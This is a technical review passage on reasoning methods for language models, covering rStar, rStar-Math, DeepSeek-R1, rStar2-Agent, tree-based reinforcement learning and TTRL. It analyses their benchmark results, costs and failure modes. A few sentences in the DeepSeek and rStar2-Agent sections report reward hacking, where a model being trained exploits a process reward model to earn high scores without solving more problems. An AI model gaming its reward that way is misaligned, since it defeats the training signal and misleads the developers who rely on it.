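On GSM8K, tree search with a vote raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 12.51% for a single chain to 27.22%. The discriminator, Phi3-mini, added another 36.69 points, bringing it to 63.91%. But Phi3-mini alone scored 83.45% with a single chain, almost 20 points more than the combined system, using a small fraction of the compute. With a vote over eight samples, Phi3-mini scored 86.35%, which also beats rStar with Mistral-7B or LLaMA3-8B as the generator.

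The next table shows how well each generator did alone and how much the discriminator improved on a vote over the same search. Phi3-mini is much stronger than most of the others on GSM8K, but not on StrategyQA.

| Generator | Single chain, GSM8K (%) | Added by Phi3-mini (points) | Single chain, StrategyQA (%) | Added by Phi3-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.51 | 36.69 | 58.82 | 5.68 |
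| Mistral-7B | 36.46 | 17.29 | 65.65 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.23 | 11.14 | 64.05 | 2.19 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.53 | 2.43 | 68.41 | 0.10 |
| Phi3-mini | 83.45 | 0.23 | 63.61 | 1.75 |

On GSM8K, the discriminator helps steadily less as the generator gets closer to Phi3-mini's level. When Phi3-mini checked its own solutions, it answered three more of the 1,319 questions correctly. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct did the same, its accuracy rose from 88.70% to 88.78%, a gain of one question. Hiding part of a solution and having the model that wrote it finish it again adds almost nothing on this benchmark.

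LLaMA2-7B's search must have found a right answer on at least 63.91% of the problems, because the discriminator never writes the solution that the system returns. This partly supports Qi and colleagues' view that small models already reason well and only need help producing and selecting the right solutions. But finding right answers doesn't mean that LLaMA2-7B could recognize them. The discriminator, Phi3-mini, could recognize them because it could usually solve the problems itself.

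The comparison with self-verification has a related flaw, because it changes the checking method and the checking model at the same time. When LLaMA3-8B judged its own solutions from rStar's search, using the backward method of Weng and colleagues, accuracy was 75.52%, compared with 85.52% with the discriminator. The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct separate the two changes. Accuracy was 86.63% when it judged its own solutions and 88.78% when it completed them, which only matched a plain vote. When Phi3-mini completed them instead, accuracy rose to 91.13%.

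### What the tree search contributed

Qi and colleagues also had the discriminator check other sets of candidates. With LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K, 128 ordinary samples checked by Phi3-mini scored 85.06%, and rStar's search with the same check scored 85.52%, a difference of six questions. Without the check, voting over the search's paths scored almost seven points higher than voting over the samples. The search evidently made right answers more common among the candidates, but with a good checker, how common they were mattered little as long as at least one candidate was right.

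The search had a slightly larger advantage in the other comparisons. It led by 1.1 points on GSM8K with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. On StrategyQA, it led by 2.0 points with LLaMA3-8B and 3.0 points with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. These gains are useful but small compared with the 17.5 points that Phi3-mini added to LLaMA3-8B's ordinary samples.

But a checker can't make up for poor candidates. When Phi3-mini checked the paths from RAP's search with LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.56% to 57.31%. RAP's paths probably lacked a right answer for many of the problems. In a test with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, RAP's accuracy levelled off after four rollouts and even declined, while rStar and voting kept improving with more attempts. This suggests that RAP's extra rollouts added few new approaches.

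### Whether the two models are peers

The best evidence for rStar's central idea comes from pairing LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with Phi3-mini, two models of roughly similar strength. Together they scored 91.13% on GSM8K, higher than either model scored alone with 128 votes (84.69% for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 88.68% for Phi3-mini).

The advantage is smaller if each model also uses tree search. A vote over Phi3-mini's own search paths scored 90.44%, and Phi3-mini checking itself scored 90.67%, six questions behind the pair. A pooled vote over both models' samples would have been a useful comparison, since it would also draw on both models but with much less computation.

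The researchers then tried different discriminators for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4, a far larger model, reached 92.57%, only 1.44 points more than Phi3-mini, and they conclude that the choice of discriminator generally doesn't matter much. However, a vote over the same paths had already scored 88.70%, so the fair comparison is how much each discriminator added to that. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself added 0.08 points, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct 0.82, Phi3-mini 2.43 and GPT-4 3.87. These gains differ greatly, although Phi3-mini, a small model, added almost two thirds as much as GPT-4.

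These figures don't show whether a good discriminator needs to make different errors from the generator or just be more capable. LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct is closely related to the generator, so the two may share many mistakes. It is also weaker than Phi3-mini on GSM8K, at 76.6% with a single chain in *Beyond Examples* (2024), a paper on a form of search that needs less compute. Either fact could explain why it helped less.

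StrategyQA is a better test of whether a second model helps by making different errors, because Phi3-mini had no general advantage there. LLaMA2-7B with Phi3-mini scored 67.25%, higher than a vote over either model's own search (61.57% and 65.50%). But across the four generators other than Phi3-mini, checking by Phi3-mini added an average of 2.2 points, compared with 1.75 when it checked itself. This average is consistent with the gains of a few points that panels of equally strong models achieved on other benchmarks.

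Qi and colleagues describe rStar as "self-play" that works without superior models, but the term fits only in the loose sense that similar models supply each other with feedback. In self-play, a game program such as AlphaZero plays against itself, the rules decide the winner, and the program learns from the result. In rStar, neither model learns anything, and no rule determines which answer is right. The process isn't very mutual either, since only the discriminator checks the other model's solutions.

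"Without superior models" is accurate if it means that the system doesn't need GPT-4 or any other very large model. Phi3-mini, the discriminator, has about half as many parameters as the four models it checked. But it was better than all four on GSM8K, and parameter count is a poor measure of skill at arithmetic word problems. Qi and colleagues compare the discriminator to a fellow student who reviews the first student's work. That comparison is reasonable for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct but less so for LLaMA2-7B, which got one problem in eight right while Phi3-mini got five in six.

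### What a search costs

With LLaMA2-7B, 32 rollouts took an average of about 167 model calls and generated 367,000 tokens per GSM8K question. With Mistral-7B, they took 149 calls and generated 349,000 tokens. Both models averaged more than 2,000 tokens per call, far more than a grade-school problem requires, so a single call evidently produces several samples, and the number of calls understates the computation involved.

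The search took about 4.5 days for the whole GSM8K test set on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or roughly five minutes per question. Qi and colleagues point out that batching the calls or spreading the work over several processors would make this much faster. Spreading the work wouldn't reduce the number of tokens, however. The discriminator takes additional time, but less than the search, because it is a smaller model and completes the paths in parallel.

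The same gains may not require such a large search for every question. *Beyond Examples* runs a tree search on 200 training problems in advance and stores the sequences of actions that worked well. For a new problem, it retrieves the five most relevant sequences and has the model follow them. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, it scored 89.6% on GSM8K, 46.6% on MATH-500 and 73.4% on StrategyQA. Its figures for rStar (91.1%, 42.9% and 71.5%) match the original paper's, so they aren't an independent replication.

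It was 7 to 22 times faster than rStar per question, even including the preparation. However, it chooses among its solutions with a process reward model followed by a vote, whereas rStar doesn't use a trained scorer. That scorer wasn't the main reason for its accuracy. Across four benchmarks, replacing the stored sequences with random ones lowered average accuracy by 10.4 points, while choosing a solution at random lowered it by 4.8.

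### Adding information from documents

Neither of rStar's models can look anything up, so if both lack a fact or have learned it wrongly, the discriminator may accept the resulting mistake. *MCTS-RAG* (2025) identifies this lack of outside knowledge as rStar's main limitation and adds document retrieval to the search. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, the method keeps rStar's subquestions and adds actions that retrieve documents before the model reasons about a question or breaks it into parts.

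*RARE* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2024) similarly extended rStar for medical questions. It added two actions that search for documents, one about the whole question and one about a subquestion, which the model then answers again. It also replaced the discriminator with a factuality scorer. The scorer splits a solution into statements, retrieves passages about each one, and has a model label each statement as supported or not. In the paper's example, three of five statements about treating an eye allergy are supported, so the solution scores 0.6. The system returns the solution with the highest score.

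They also ran the original rStar on newer models and unfamiliar questions, which makes their paper a partial replication. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over three medical benchmarks. i-MedRAG, the retrieval method in the fourth column, has the model generate follow-up queries over several rounds but doesn't use tree search.

| Model | Single chain | Vote | Retrieval without tree search | rStar | RARE |
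|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 53.37 | 55.14 | 60.41 | 60.92 | 63.82 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 62.76 | 64.60 | 71.21 | 70.56 | 73.84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 75.71 | 77.47 | 80.49 | 81.63 | 84.51 |

rStar beat voting by four to six points for all three models, so its advantage is not confined to school mathematics or to the original team's experiments. Retrieval without tree search did about as well as rStar, and combining retrieval with the search did better than either. This is what we would expect if search makes better use of what a model already knows and retrieval supplies facts that it lacks.

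Their results on commonsense questions are less reliable as a replication. They report 71.57% on StrategyQA for rStar with LLaMA 3.1 8B, the same figure Qi and colleagues gave for the older LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, so they may have copied the number rather than measured it. On these tasks, rStar generated an average of 92,600 tokens per question, compared with about 400 for a single chain, and gained 4.5 points. RARE generated 119,900 tokens and gained 9.1.

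To see which parts of RARE helped, Tran and colleagues tested them separately on 250 medical exam questions with the 8B model. rStar scored 70.0%. Replacing its discriminator with the factuality scorer raised this to 71.4%. Keeping the discriminator and adding the two retrieval actions instead gave 73.2%, and all the changes together gave 74.8%. These differences are only a few questions each, but they suggest that documents help more while the model is writing a solution than when a scorer checks it afterwards.

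The factuality scorer agreed with two medical experts on about 85% of roughly 100 statements, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But its score is an average that weights every statement in a solution equally, even though some matter more than others. A solution with nine supported background facts and one unsupported diagnosis would score 0.9, while one with a supported diagnosis and two unsupported minor remarks among its ten statements would score only 0.8.

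## Training a model on the results of its own search

rStar does not update either of its models after a search, so the hundredth question takes as much computation as the first. A developer with labelled problems can retain the benefit of searching by training a model on the successful solutions it finds. Wei and colleagues describe this as turning compute-intensive deliberation at answer time into lasting changes in the model's parameters.

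One round of the loop has four stages:

1. The model searches for solutions to each training problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the labels and keeps the solutions that match.
3. The program scores each step by how often the solutions containing it ended correctly.
4. The model trains on the best solutions, and a second model learns from the step scores how to judge new steps.

The next round starts with the improved pair, which can solve harder problems and so produce harder training examples. The reward here comes from the labels, rather than from a vote as in rStar. When the model is later given a question without a label, it has to rely on the trained scorer instead.

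### What a step score measures

Suppose the search continues from a step eight times and six of the continuations reach the right answer. The step's score is 6/8 = 0.75, which estimates the probability that this model will reach the right answer from that step. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.97.

A false step can also score well if the model often reaches the right answer anyway. In the cyclist problem, a model might write that the stops are 60 − 20 = 40 miles apart, which is false. If it then subtracts the last 15 miles, it still gets the correct answer, 25. If it recovers this way six times out of eight, the false step gets a score of 0.75. Conversely, a correct first step on a hard problem can score 0 because the model can't do the rest.

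Scores like these became a way to train process reward models without paying people to label steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used human judgments of individual steps, so a wrong step was marked wrong even if the model later recovered by luck. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, point out that such labels are expensive and that even experts grade steps inconsistently. Math-Shepherd, an early system, replaced the human judgments with labels from sampled continuations. This made labels plentiful, but a bad step could now be labeled good if the model could recover from it.

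### How rStar-Math builds its training data

rStar-Math comes from the same group at Microsoft Research Asia as rStar. It trains two models with 7 billion parameters each, one that proposes steps and one that scores them. The training set has 747,000 mathematics problems with final answers, mostly from public collections.

Each step has a sentence of reasoning, written as a comment, and Python code that carries it out. In the cyclist problem, the comment might read "the second stop is 15 miles before the end", and the code would compute 60 − 15. A program runs the new code with the code from all earlier steps and drops the step if anything crashes. This prevents arithmetic errors because the computer does the calculations. Guan and colleagues call the resulting solutions "step-by-step verified", which is too strong. Code based on wrong reasoning can also run without error, such as code that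 computes 60 − 20 and labels the result as the distance between the stops.

The search scores a finished path +1 if its answer matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A step's value is the average score of the paths through it. If six of eight paths succeed, the value is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, which is the earlier success rate of 0.75 converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

Earlier methods trained a scorer to reproduce such values. Guan and colleagues use them only to choose examples. At each point in a solution, the program takes the two next steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high ones must lead to a right answer and the low ones to a wrong answer. This makes four pairs of a good and a bad step that follow the same earlier text. If the scorer gives them $r^+$ and $r^-$, training reduces

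$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}$$

which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the good step leads by 2, the largest possible difference. Guan and colleagues call the result a process preference model.

Pairs help because ranking two steps correctly is easier than estimating their values. Suppose the model's true rates of finishing correctly from two steps are 75% and 62.5%. With eight continuations from each, the worse step will have more correct finishes about one time in five. If the rates are 75% and 12.5%, this happens less than once in a thousand. Choosing pairs with widely separated values therefore removes much of the random noise, but it doesn't help with a wrong step that the model usually repairs, because that step really does have a high value.

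### Four rounds

The table shows how the system developed. The last two columns give the newly trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, first with a single attempt and then with a search over eight paths, guided by that round's scorer.

| Round | Model that produced the data | Training problems solved (%) | Single attempt (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | 58.8 | not reported |
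| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 60.17 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | Model from round 1 | 66.60 | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| 3 | Model and scorer from round 2 | 77.86 | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Model and scorer from round 3 | 90.25 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

Better models explain only part of the rise in problems solved, because the search also made more attempts in later rounds, which raises coverage with any model. It used 8 rollouts per problem in the first round and 16 in the second, plus another 16 for problems it had not solved. In the fourth round, it used up to 128 extra rollouts on the hardest problems.

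When Guan and colleagues examined 20 of the problems that remained unsolved, they found that 19 had wrong labels. Many of the unsolved problems were synthetic. GPT-4 had written competition problems for the training set, and the team had kept a problem if at least three of GPT-4's ten solutions agreed, using the agreed answer as the label. The team later dropped synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the paths matched the label. That filter can catch an error that only GPT-4 makes, but it keeps a wrong label whenever the smaller model makes the same mistake.

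### What the headline result compares

With 64 search paths per question, the final system scored 90.0% on MATH-500 and 53.3% on AIME 2024, an average of 8 out of 15 problems on each of the two AIME papers. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 85.5% on MATH-500 and 44.6% on AIME 2024. The final system's scores were unusually high for a small model in January 2025.

The often-quoted rise from 58.8% to 90.0% is the difference between one attempt by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 64-path search by the trained model. Training raised single-attempt accuracy to 78.4%. Searching over eight paths added 11 points, and expanding the search to 64 paths added another 0.6. On AIME, the original model solved no problems, while the trained model solved 26.7% without search and 50.0% with a search over 16 paths.

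A path also takes many more tokens than an ordinary sample, because the search generates 32 candidates for every step. One path took an average of 5,453 tokens on MATH-500, so 64 paths take about 350,000. Guan and colleagues compare their system with best-of-N at the same number of finished solutions, which doesn't account for the extra tokens. In that comparison, rStar-Math beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model, paired with a scorer ten times the size, by only 1.0 point on MATH-500 but by 23.3 points on AIME.

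### Whether a stronger model taught it

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct wrote the solutions for the first round of rStar-Math. It has 236 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MATH-500, compared with 58.8% for the model that learned from it. More than half of the total rise in single-attempt accuracy came in that round. The paper nevertheless says that rStar-Math works "without distillation from superior models", though distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, one.

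The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. After the first round, the small model trained only on solutions it had found itself, and it continued to improve, from 69.6% to 78.4%. By the end it beat the larger model on five of seven benchmarks and trailed it on GSM8K and a set of 40 competition problems. A student that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to do this. The additional information came from the labels, which the program used to choose which of the student's own attempts to keep.

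The paper's other small models had more help. Phi3-mini, for instance, was trained on solutions from the final Qwen model and used that model's scorer, so its rise from 41.4% to 86.4% is not an example of a model improving itself.

### Which parts mattered

To test the training data, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on different sets of solutions. It scored 72.4% on MATH-500 after training on randomly sampled solutions with right answers, 73.4% after training on solutions that a scorer had picked from 32 samples, and 78.4% after training on solutions from the search. On AIME, the three versions solved 3, 4 and 8 of the 30 problems. Choosing solutions by their steps probably helped, but the search also solved more of the hard problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

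Most of the full system's gain between the first round and the last came from better scoring of steps. With the solver from the first round held fixed, replacing the first scorer with the fourth raised accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing the solver as well added only 2.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that the information in the scores limits tree search.

The preference pairs made a smaller difference. A scorer trained directly on the step values reached 88.2%, against 89.4% with pairs, and solved one fewer AIME problem. A scorer of whole solutions, used with best-of-N, reached 82.6%. This last comparison also changes the amount of computation, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from grading individual steps.

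### DeepSeek's failed attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published the same month by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an attempt at much the same loop. The researchers divided answers into steps, searched for solutions with MCTS and a trained value model, trained both the language model and the value model on the results, and repeated. They report that text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and that when they limited the number of branches at each node, the search could get stuck on a mediocre approach. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide every step. Search helped when the model answered questions, but they could not use it to improve the model round after round.

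The researchers also had disappointing results with process reward models. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. The model being trained learned to exploit the scorer, earning high scores without solving more problems, which is called reward hacking. A scorer that is useful for ranking a fixed set of solutions can still be vulnerable to this, because training pushes the model toward whatever the scorer overrates.

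DeepSeek's researchers give no scores for these attempts and say that the failures don't prove the methods unworkable. Their evidence against search is mostly that something simpler worked. They trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning without a tree or a step scorer. For each question, the model writes 16 complete solutions. A program checks each final answer against the label and gives a reward $r_i$ (there is also a small requirement about format). The advantage of solution $i$ is

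$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it rewards a false step followed by a recovery as much as a sound step. It is cruder than rStar-Math in this respect, but it has no learned scorer to exploit, and a habit that only occasionally leads to right answers becomes less common over many thousands of questions. Rewarding recoveries may even be useful, since it teaches the model to notice errors and go back. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did this more often as training went on. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt,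 and to 86.7% with a vote over 16 attempts.

That model has 671 billion parameters, so its score can't be compared with rStar-Math's. Both teams also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which allows a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024. The rStar-Math version scored 16.7% with a single attempt and 43.3% with a search over 16 paths. The single-attempt scores are roughly level, given that the two teams used different training problems and 16.7% is only 5 problems out of 30. At this size, plain reinforcement learning was not clearly better, and rStar-Math's advantage came from its search at test time.

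Training on a strong model's solutions beat both. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from the finished DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, slightly more than rStar-Math scored with 64 searched paths.

### The Microsoft team drops the tree

Seven months later, members of the rStar-Math team adopted the simpler approach in *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a variant of GRPO, using no tree search or step scorer. They argue that rewards for individual steps need careful tuning, are prone to reward hacking, and can discourage exploration early in training.

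The model can still stop in the middle of a solution, run a Python program, read the output and continue. In one example, the task was to find the smallest prime $p$ whose square divides $n^4 + 1$ for some $n$, and then the smallest such $n$. The model wrote a search program that returned 17 and 110, then ran a second program to confirm that $17^2$ divides $110^4 + 1$.

Because the reward depended only on the final answer, a correct solution earned full reward even if its code crashed along the way, and about 10% of the code calls in the 14B model's correct solutions still contained errors. Shang and colleagues kept the reward but changed which solutions the model learned from. The model writes 32 solutions per question and trains on 16 of them. Training uses a random half of the wrong solutions and half of the correct ones, chosen with a preference for those with few code errors. The share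 of code calls with errors then kept falling, accuracy rose faster, and solutions became shorter.

Adding a finer filter that selected against repetitive solutions lowered accuracy, because it counted useful checks as repetition. For example, a model that runs nearly the same program on a second input may be testing its answer.

After 510 training steps, which took one week on 64 processors, the final model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.8% on AIME 2025, averaged over 16 single attempts. It used about 9,300 tokens to solve an AIME 2024 problem, whereas 64 rStar-Math paths would take about a million. Some of the improvement over rStar-Math comes from starting with a newer and larger model. Qwen's own reasoning version of the same 14B model scored 79.3% and 70.4%, so the new method reached about the same accuracy with about a third fewer tokens.

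Training past step 510 made the model collapse, and none of the fixes that Shang and colleagues tried prevented it. They suspect that their method can bring out the reasoning ability a model acquired in its original training but can't reliably extend it, though one collapse is weak evidence for such a general limit.

### Trees inside reinforcement learning

Other researchers have returned to tree-structured sampling, now within reinforcement learning. GRPO draws complete solutions independently. In a tree version, as *CATPO* (2026) explains, the model writes several continuations at each step, so sibling branches share everything before the split. If one sibling usually leads to a right answer and another doesn't, the difference must come from the split or what follows it, and training can specifically reward that part of the solution.

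*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea with MCTS to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through long reinforcement learning. It ran the search only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time. If the search found no right answer, *DeepSearch* trained the model against the wrong path it was most confident about. This gave an average of 62.95% over six benchmarks, compared with 62.09% when the wrong path was chosen at random. Voting tends to preserve confident errors, but here the label shows that they are wrong.

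DeepSearch raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.70% to 62.95%, using 330 GPU hours. Ordinary training for about the same time reached 61.78%, and nearly six times as much reached only 62.02%, which suggests that the search produced a gain that more ordinary training did not. But a basic version of the search lowered accuracy to 60.27%, and the improvement appeared only after several changes, which the researchers evaluated on the same six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the training of the starting model, but this is misleading because DeepSearch builds on that model, which had already taken 24,000 GPU hours to train.

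TreePO, a related method, uses the tree mainly to save computation. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reusing the stored computation for shared beginnings. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues found that tree-based methods such as TreePO perform about as well as GRPO and its variants. Zhang and colleagues improved on standard MCTS by 4.96 and 4.37 points when they used their learned visit counts in both training and search, but this compares two tree methods.

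In contrast, *TreeRPO* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.9 points over GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, with 18.1% fewer tokens per answer. It estimates a reward for each step from the branches below it. The model was again small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and both methods trained it for only 360 steps. A tree gives more precise credit for each step, but solutions that share a beginning also share its mistakes, so the same number of finished solutions covers fewer approaches. This tradeoff could explain why the gains over GRPO range from a few points to nothing.

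## Training a model on its own majority answer

All these training methods use labels to decide which solutions to reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces the label with a vote among the model's own answers.

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program treats the most frequent final answer, $\hat a$, as if it were the label. A solution with answer $a_i$ gets the reward

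$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. The next time the question comes up, a new majority vote over the updated model's solutions sets the substitute label, so the label can change during training.

### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's questions, without the labels, and then tested it on the same questions. This setup suits someone with a fixed batch of unlabelled questions to answer, but the results are weaker evidence of how the model would do on questions it sees only once. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in per cent before and after training.

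| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the 7B mathematics model improved almost as fast as it did with the true labels. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, the 1.5B model's single-attempt accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with a 16-sample vote.

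Some of this improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its solutions and state its answers properly, rather than from better reasoning. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, fewer than the 36.3% it solved at the middle level of difficulty. It also used about 2,300 tokens on each easy problem, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL on the easy problems alone, it solved 71.2% of them in about 620 tokens each. The model seems to have been able to do much of the mathematics already, but often failed to give a readable answer. Training on the majority answer can correct this, because a solution with no readable answer rarely matches the majority.

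An experiment in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Applying TTRL to the same 1.5B model using only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%, four fifths of the gain from training on MATH-500 itself. Thirty very hard problems can't teach much of the mathematics in MATH-500, so the model may have learned to finish its solutions instead.

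### Why training sharpens what the model already prefers

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by $e$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This update is the exact solution if training maximizes the reward minus an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the current distribution. Suppose also that the leading answer starts at 45% and a rival at 35%, with the remaining 20% spread over stray answers.

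| | Leading answer | Rival | Stray answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| After one update | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| After two updates | 86% | 9% | 5% |

If the leading answer is wrong and the rival is right, two updates leave the model 86% wrong and 9% right. If the leading answer is right, the same two updates raise accuracy from 45% to 86%. Correctness doesn't enter the calculation. A leading answer that starts with probability $p$ has, after $k$ updates, probability

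$$p_k = \frac{p\,e^k}{p\,e^k + 1 - p}$$

which approaches 1 in either case. With one question of each kind, single-attempt accuracy averages 40% before training and approaches 50%, exactly what a large vote would have scored without any training. In this idealised version, TTRL just builds the result of the vote into the model.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about a family of methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. All of them converge toward a sharper version of the model's initial distribution, which helps if the model's confidence correlates with correctness and does harm otherwise.

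Real training can do better than the idealised rule because an update on one question also changes the model's answers to others. If the model learns to finish its solutions on questions where the majority answer is right, the majority answer may become right on other questions too. This is presumably how TTRL can exceed the original model's voting accuracy.

Chance also matters early on. In a vote over 64 samples, the 35% answer beats the 45% answer about 18% of the time. One such win would raise it to 59% under the idealised rule, and it would nearly always win from then on. But if the 45% answer wins first, the other answer's chance of winning the next vote falls to a few in a million. Real updates are much smaller, so the outcome takes many votes to settle, but an early lead still tends to grow.

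Zuo and colleagues offer another reason, which they call a "lucky hit", why TTRL works on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong solutions gave a different answer, so they correctly got zero.

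Most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces a wrong answer, so the 92% is only limited reassurance. Suppose 32 solutions include five with the same wrong answer, two with the right one and 25 with assorted other wrong answers. The majority vote rewards only the five, so 25 of the 32 rewards (78%) are correct, because the 25 other wrong solutions rightly get no reward. GRPO then gives each of the five an advantage of +2.32 and every other solution, including the two right ones, −0.43, so training makes only the five's wrong answer more likely.

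### Collapse under a wrong majority

The majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME 2024. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues also observe that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each level of MATH-500 separately, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

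A task can also be too unfamiliar for voting to help. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500 but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 0.8% on the puzzles.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a collapse while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the majority answer was almost never right. During training, the share of samples giving the majority answer rose to nearly one, while accuracy fell to zero.

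The model's accuracy could not fall far, since it started at 0.8%. The same model's result on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions is more worrying, because TTRL lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what random guessing would score on ten-option questions.

Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on five small models and six benchmarks. The trained model scored higher than the starting model in 23 of 30 combinations, scored lower in four, and collapsed in three. All seven failures involved the three weakest models rather than Qwen2.5-7B or the specialized mathematics model. Wang and colleagues scored each model at the end of a fixed training period rather than at its best point. They also trained for longer, making 240 passes through the AIME problems where Zuo and colleagues made 80, so a late collapse had more time to appear.

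Accuracy rose and then fell with every self-rewarding method that He and colleagues tried. The methods differed only in when accuracy began to fall, which depended mainly on what the model knew beforehand. They also report that training on a small set of questions avoids collapse, even if the model's initial preferences are all wrong. The AIME 2025 result is hard to reconcile with this, since that benchmark has only 30 problems, and it shows at least that a small dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid collapse.

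In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and TTRL mostly made them more consistent on those. The models got worse on another 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

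Their "extinction window" is the early period in which the right answer still wins some votes on problems that the model will eventually get wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer at first won about 58% of the votes on such problems, but almost none by the last third of training. So on many of these problems, the right answer started out ahead or close behind and lost its votes during training.

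The size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that the Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, by an average of 63 points. That alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and the only group of problems on which the model improved made up 0.2% of the total. Yet the paper also reports that accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may come from different stages of training or different sampling settings.

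### What the remedies add

More samples can't correct a wrong majority, and Wang and colleagues argue that even identifying one generally requires outside information. It therefore matters what information each remedy adds.

Liao and colleagues have a second model read each solution and write a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one. In the question where 45% of solutions give the wrong answer and 35% give the right one, if the check confirmed 20% of the wrong solutions and 60% of the right ones, the wrong answer's weight would be $0.45 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.2) = 0.81$ and the right answer's would be $0.35 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.6) = 1.19$, so the label would change to the right answer.

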